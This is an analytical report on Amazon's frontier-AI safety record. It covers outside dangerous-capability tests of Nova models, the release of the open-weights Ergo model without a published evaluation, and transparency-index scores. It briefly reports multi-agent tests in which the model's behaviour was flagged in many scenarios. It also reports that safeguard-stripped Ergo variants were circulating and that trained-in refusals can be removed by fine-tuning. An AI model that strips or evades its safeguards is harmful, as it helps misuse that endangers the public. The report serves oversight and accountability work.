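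Those other tests were simulations in which several copies of the model worked on a project while an adversary set up awkward situations. Reviewers' software flagged behaviour in 56 of 100 scenarios for Premier and 33 for Nova Pro. Amazon reported that none of it crossed a threshold, but did not describe what the agents had done.

### What changed with Nova 2

Amazon announced Nova 2 in December 2025 as a family of four models, according to its technical report. Amazon appears to have published a full evaluation of only Nova 2 Lite, although it promised reports on later Nova models as they became generally available. The Lite report came out in January 2026, a month after the model. It also covers Nova Act, a tool that automates work in a web browser, because Act runs on a customised version of Lite.

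This time Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that Lite was below the overall weapons threshold but gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that Amazon added filters and monitoring in response. This is the clearest case in Amazon's published work of a test leading to a new safeguard. The report doesn't say how large the effect was or whether anyone repeated the study with the new filters in place.

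Lite also scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. Premier scored 30%, but the report on Premier six months earlier did not include that result. Answering such questions doesn't require laboratory skill, but scores above the experts' average deserved more discussion than the single sentence they received.

The report describes the hacking threshold inconsistently. In one place, Krishna and colleagues describe it as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit vulnerabilities, while the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. The "non-expert" wording makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model has to do much more for a complete novice. Krishna and colleagues return to the framework's wording when they conclude that Lite stayed below the threshold.

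METR again agreed with Amazon on automated research, this time relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information that put an upper limit on how long the model could have been used internally before release. METR evidently considered that period relevant to the risk, even though Amazon's promise to withhold a model doesn't cover it.

### Ergo and the loss of control over weights

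Amazon released Ergo, its new open-weights model, after Prasad had left. Senior vice president Peter DeSantis is now responsible for Amazon's foundation models, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", so the framework should apply to it. In that framework, Amazon promised to publish information about a frontier model's safety evaluation in connection with the model's launch. No such evaluation of Ergo appears to have been public in the first days after its release. Amazon may just be late again, but the delay matters more for a model that people can download, because Amazon can't recall the copies if a later test goes badly.

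The Nova results can't substitute for the missing ones. METR cleared Premier on automated research because Premier's solutions failed or performed poorly, whereas Amazon advertises that Ergo carries out long tasks by itself and checks its own work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Amazon measured 46.2% for Ergo and 13.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a leading closed model of the previous generation.

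Releasing the weights also removes most of the protections that Amazon relied on for Nova. Its staff judged Premier safe with refusal training, content filters and continuous monitoring in place. On Bedrock, Amazon can still filter requests and cut off a customer who abuses the model. Someone who runs a downloaded copy gets only the refusals trained into the weights, and can train them out. Amazon acknowledges this danger in its framework, which lists protecting weights from unauthorised access as a way to stop attackers removing guardrails.

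Amazon says in the framework that it trains models to resist malicious fine-tuning, but Ergo's resistance doesn't seem to have lasted long. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, reported the day after launch that variants with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights. Ergo's licence forbids deliberately bypassing its safeguards, and anyone who uses these variants breaches it, but Amazon has to identify them before it can enforce the licence. Hardware is a more practical obstacle, since the smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, though a criminal group with money could rent them.

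Amazon's best defence would be that Ergo adds little to what people can already download. Under the framework, only help beyond existing tools counts towards the weapons and hacking thresholds. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weights model, beat Ergo by 63.3% to 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and also beat it on most of the other public benchmarks Amazon reported. The argument is plausible, but Amazon would need evidence about weapons and hacking specifically, which coding scores don't provide.

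### Newer pledges and binding rules

Amazon was not among the six companies that had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report of 3 December. Those deadlines implemented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September, so Amazon probably didn't sign the accord. It is unclear whether Amazon was among the ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November.

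Amazon signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report before putting such a model on the market. The public may see only a summary, so regulators could hold an evaluation of Ergo that Amazon hasn't published. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

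The Act also requires a public summary of training data. Amazon last updated the one for Nova 2 Lite on 27 July 2026, according to *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin. AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2*, an undated entry for the same model under another name, records no summary, which suggests that Amazon published it some time after the model's launch.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the companies it covers to do some of what Amazon's framework leaves out. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

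Whether these duties apply to Ergo depends on how much computation Amazon used to train it. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the EU threshold at about 30 trillion tokens and California's at about 300 trillion. Among large open models from 2025, Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion. With a similar amount of data, Ergo could be above or below the EU threshold. It is probably below California's, unless Amazon used far more data or much more computation for reinforcement learning, which California also counts.

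## How did outside evaluators rate Amazon's openness about safety?

About a week after Nova's launch, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked Prasad on stage where the training data had come from. Prasad replied that "we don't disclose the specifics of the data" but said Amazon used publicly available data, its proprietary data, and data it licensed "from many providers". When Kahn remarked that licensing was becoming the norm, Prasad said trust with publishers was very important and Amazon wanted to use data the right way. He didn't name a publisher or a dataset, or explain why Amazon withheld the details.

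Authors and newspapers can't learn from Prasad's answer whether Amazon used their work. But he broke no promise by giving it, because Amazon had agreed at the White House to report its models' abilities, limits and suitable uses, but not their training data. Outside evaluators have asked for much more than Amazon promised.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed outside assessment is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have published three times. It measures how much a company publishes about how it built, tested and distributes its main model. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, on subjects from the water used in training to protection for whistleblowers.

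For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on themselves, and only seven did, including Amazon. The researchers compiled answers for six others, including Anthropic, from public documents. They scored each indicator one or zero, and companies could add to their answers. When asked about the stages of its model's release, Amazon first replied "No disclosure." It later added that staff and customers had tried the model in a private beta for four to five weeks, and it received the point.

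| Edition | Model scored | Amazon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Titan Text | 12 | 37 |
| May 2024 | Titan Text Express | 41 | 58 |
| December 2025 | Nova Premier | 39 | 40.7 |

These totals aren't directly comparable. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already made public. In 2024 companies could release new information through their reports, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues attribute much of that year's rise to this change (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). For 2025 the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

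Amazon's two-point drop in 2025 therefore doesn't show that it became more secretive. Its score was 17 points below the average in 2024 but less than two below it in 2025, because other companies' scores fell more. OpenAI's fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

Amazon came sixth of the 13 companies. IBM was first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney were last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose more than the rest, but Amazon fits that pattern poorly, since the other three such companies averaged 78, twice its score.

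The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. AWS gave Premier an end-of-life date in September 2026, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), so Amazon's current score is for a model it has retired. The researchers haven't scored Ergo.

### Inside the report on Nova Premier

Amazon's 39 points came mostly from its policies and very little from how it built the model:

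| Subject | Points |
|---|---|
| Training data | 3 of 20 |
| Computation, energy and water | 1 of 9 |
| Training methods, cost and staff | 2 of 5 |
| The model's design, access and abilities | 4 of 12 |
| Risks and safeguards | 5 of 10 |
| Release and distribution | 6 of 8 |
| Usage, users and benefits | 1 of 12 |
| Flaw reporting, feedback and work with governments | 4 of 7 |
| Permitted behaviour, use policies and oversight | 13 of 17 |

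The first 25 indicators cover data and the main facts about computation. Amazon earned four of them, including one for saying that it trained Nova on its own cloud. When asked how much data it had used, Amazon instead gave the amount of text the model can read at once.

It also withheld Premier's energy use, carbon emissions and water use. When Kahn asked about energy in the same interview, Prasad said "I want AI to be sustainable" and described more efficient chips and renewable power. Without a figure for any model, outsiders cannot tell how much those measures offset the growth in training.

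The indicator on licensed data shows how strict the scoring was. The researchers asked for Amazon's five largest licensed sources by volume, and Amazon answered that it had announced an agreement allowing it to train models on New York Times content. They gave this a zero because Amazon hadn't said whether the Times was its only licensed source. Prasad had already told Fortune that there were many providers, so the answer was incomplete, although it named a real partner. The answer also may not apply to Premier, because Amazon and the Times announced their deal in late May 2025, a month after the model's release.

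### What Amazon disclosed about risk

Amazon did better on risks and safeguards. It earned points for listing the risks it considers, saying which safeguard addresses which risk, and describing how it protects model weights from theft. It also earned one for the thresholds in its safety framework. Most of the points it missed were for evidence outsiders could use to check its conclusions.

One of them required numerical results for most of the risks on Amazon's own list. Amazon had figures for dangerous capabilities and harmful content, but none for fairness, robustness or privacy. It has since published a fairness result for a newer model. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) reports safe responses to 95.8% of about 1,400 prompts designed to draw out biased answers, but it still gives no score for robustness or privacy.

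Amazon also didn't earn the point for outside testing before release. It named its testers, including METR and Nemesys, and said that it pays its outside evaluators, but it hadn't disclosed the terms of those arrangements. The terms matter because a company that can edit or block an evaluator's report can publish only flattering ones. Amazon published criticisms from both METR and Nemesys, which is some evidence against heavy editing, but readers can't tell what else the evaluators wanted to say.

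Amazon also didn't publish test results from before and after it added its safeguards. Such results would have helped with Premier, because Amazon's filters interfered with some of the hacking tests. In January 2026 Krishna and colleagues described their evaluation of Nova 2 Lite as a "transparent template" for safety audits by other organisations. Amazon had told the index that, for Premier, it doesn't release the code or prompts another organisation would need to repeat its risk tests.

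Amazon's last miss was an oversight. When asked to list its commitments to governments, it named the G7 code of conduct and the AI safety summits but left out the White House commitments, so it scored zero on that question.

Premier earned a point for showing users its intermediate reasoning on request. Nova 2 Lite replaces that reasoning with the word "REDACTED", and AWS advises customers who need to audit a model's reasoning to consider this limitation carefully. AWS doesn't say why it hides the text. Under the 2025 rules, Amazon would need to justify hiding the reasoning to keep the point.

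### Did Amazon keep its White House promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Amazon met 20 of the 30 indicators (66.7%), the same as Meta. The average was 53%, and scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI.

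Amazon's ten misses included:

- A programme to detect insider threats, which only Anthropic had disclosed.
- One of the other two indicators on protecting model weights.
- Sharing non-public information with a government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- Red teaming that covered every risk named in the commitments, which the same two companies had done.
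- Giving trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, where only Google and Inflection succeeded.
- Helping the public understand AI, where every company failed.

Most of the industry missed these too, so they don't set Amazon apart. But in the study, Amazon trailed OpenAI and Anthropic on testing and on working with governments, the commitments most closely connected with dangerous capabilities. The study's cutoff came about six weeks before Amazon published its safety framework, and some of the company's later disclosures might have earned points.

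Amazon got full marks on watermarking, including for a tool that checks whether its models made an image. That seems generous, since it is unclear whether the public could ever check an image from Canvas.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when a company's documents fell short and when the researchers found none. They acknowledge that this can be unfair, because only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting, and a company could have fulfilled the others privately. They defend the scoring on the grounds that companies made the commitments publicly and have said they support transparency.

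The scoring also involved considerable judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 76%, and the group settled the rest by discussion. Companies earned about half of all the points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. A gap of two indicators, such as the one between Amazon and Microsoft, therefore means little. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of the four people who wrote the study, also worked on the transparency index, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

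### Ratings of the safety framework

Evaluators have paid less attention to the quality of Amazon's safety plans. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, a quick review of the policies that companies published for the 2023 summit in Britain, gave Amazon 58%. It praised the section on data centres' physical security but called the document short. Amazon lost points because it didn't commit to outside audits or consider sharing more information with governments. Amazon has since brought in METR and other outside testers, so the criticism about audits is partly out of date.

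METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon among nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, but it does not grade how well Amazon wrote its thresholds.

The most demanding method comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. The method has 65 criteria, such as whether a company uses third-party testers and whether it says how often it evaluates its models. According to Semafor, a framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's chief executive, told Semafor that writing plans down had been a big step for many companies, but that many remained "far from what experts consider to be adequate".

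The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on risk assessment, safety frameworks and four other areas. The 2025 editions didn't include Amazon, and it is unclear whether *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* does.

### Amazon's training-data summary for the EU

EU law now requires companies to answer the question Kahn asked Prasad. A company that has put a new general-purpose model on the European market since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data, using an official template. The European Commission could enforce this only from 2 August 2026, and most companies waited to publish. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

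Amazon also waited to publish its summary. It launched Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025, but the model's service card still had no summary in May 2026. The card now includes one dated 27 July, six days before enforcement began.

The undated AI Accountability Lab page that records no summary for "Amazon Nova 2" doesn't contradict this. The page appears to be an old entry that nobody removed, since it isn't in *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), the lab's current list of all its assessments. That list does record a missing summary for another Amazon model, Nova 2 Sonic.

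AIAL grades the summaries it finds with 242 checks that Blankvoort and colleagues designed. Some measure transparency, or whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The others measure usefulness, or whether people such as copyright holders can find, understand and act on the information. AIAL gave Nova 2 Lite's summary 72% for transparency and 62% for usefulness, a C+ on both. The summary scored 100% for consistency but only 60% for completeness, and its section on how Amazon processed the data scored 17% for completeness. It also lacks the list of large public datasets that the template calls for. Amazon had withheld the same information from the transparency index, and Prasad had withheld it from Kahn.

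This result is decent by the standards of Amazon's rivals. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has a higher grade than Amazon's for transparency, and all of theirs have lower grades for usefulness. Smaller developers have done much better, and the French company Pleias has an A+ on both measures. IBM came first in the transparency index by a wide margin but has four models on AIAL's list of missing summaries, so a company's reputation for openness can depend a lot on which documents evaluators ask for.

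### Disclosure is not the same as safety

The transparency index measures whether Amazon discloses what it does. Three indicators cover which safeguards a company added after the main stage of training, which risks they address and how well they work. Under the written rules, even a company that declares it has no such safeguards gets all three points. Amazon described seven kinds of safeguard but not how well they work, and got two points.

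The index also gave Amazon a point for disclosing that it doesn't coordinate evaluations with any government, while Wang and colleagues gave it a zero for not sharing information with one. Both scores follow from the evaluators' own rules, but only the zero reflects badly on Amazon's conduct.

Amazon also got a point for explaining how outsiders can report flaws in its models. Its reward programme for these reports bars participants from sharing their findings with any third party, "publicly or privately". A researcher who found a way round Nova's safeguards and reported it through the programme wouldn't be allowed to warn the companies that use the model. Amazon hasn't said whether it would take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith, and it scored zero on that.

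The scores can also make a company look worse than it is. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and very probably watches for insider threats, but it got no credit for this because it hadn't published the evidence. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of how a company guards its weights could help thieves, but they point out that at least one company satisfied each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably say more without added danger. This is a good argument for publishing a general description of security, since the indicators don't require anything an attacker could use directly.

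Amazon has rarely given reasons for withholding information. Its usual reply to the index was that it "does not disclose this information publicly". AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* names no sources and gives no reason, saying only that its datasets could range "from thousands to trillions of data points". Commercial and legal caution would explain much of this, since a list of sources would help rivals and help copyright holders decide whom to sue. AWS would also bear much of the cost of those lawsuits, because it promises to protect customers against copyright claims over Nova's outputs and training data.

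The index's rules make some allowance for such reasons. A company that can't reveal what it pays for licensed data gets the point if it says that its contracts forbid disclosure, but Amazon didn't say this. Wan and colleagues could also point to IBM's score of 95 as proof that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose because its models aren't at the frontier.

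Amazon scored one point out of 12 on usage, the area where it has its best excuse. It told the index's evaluators that Nova's developers can't see usage data from Bedrock, which fits its promise not to store customers' prompts. A company that keeps this promise can't easily publish a sample of what people ask its models, so stronger privacy for customers can lower its disclosure score. But the excuse doesn't cover the indicator that requires only the number of queries a month. AWS charges customers by the token, so it already measures how much they use the models and could publish a total without reading any prompts.
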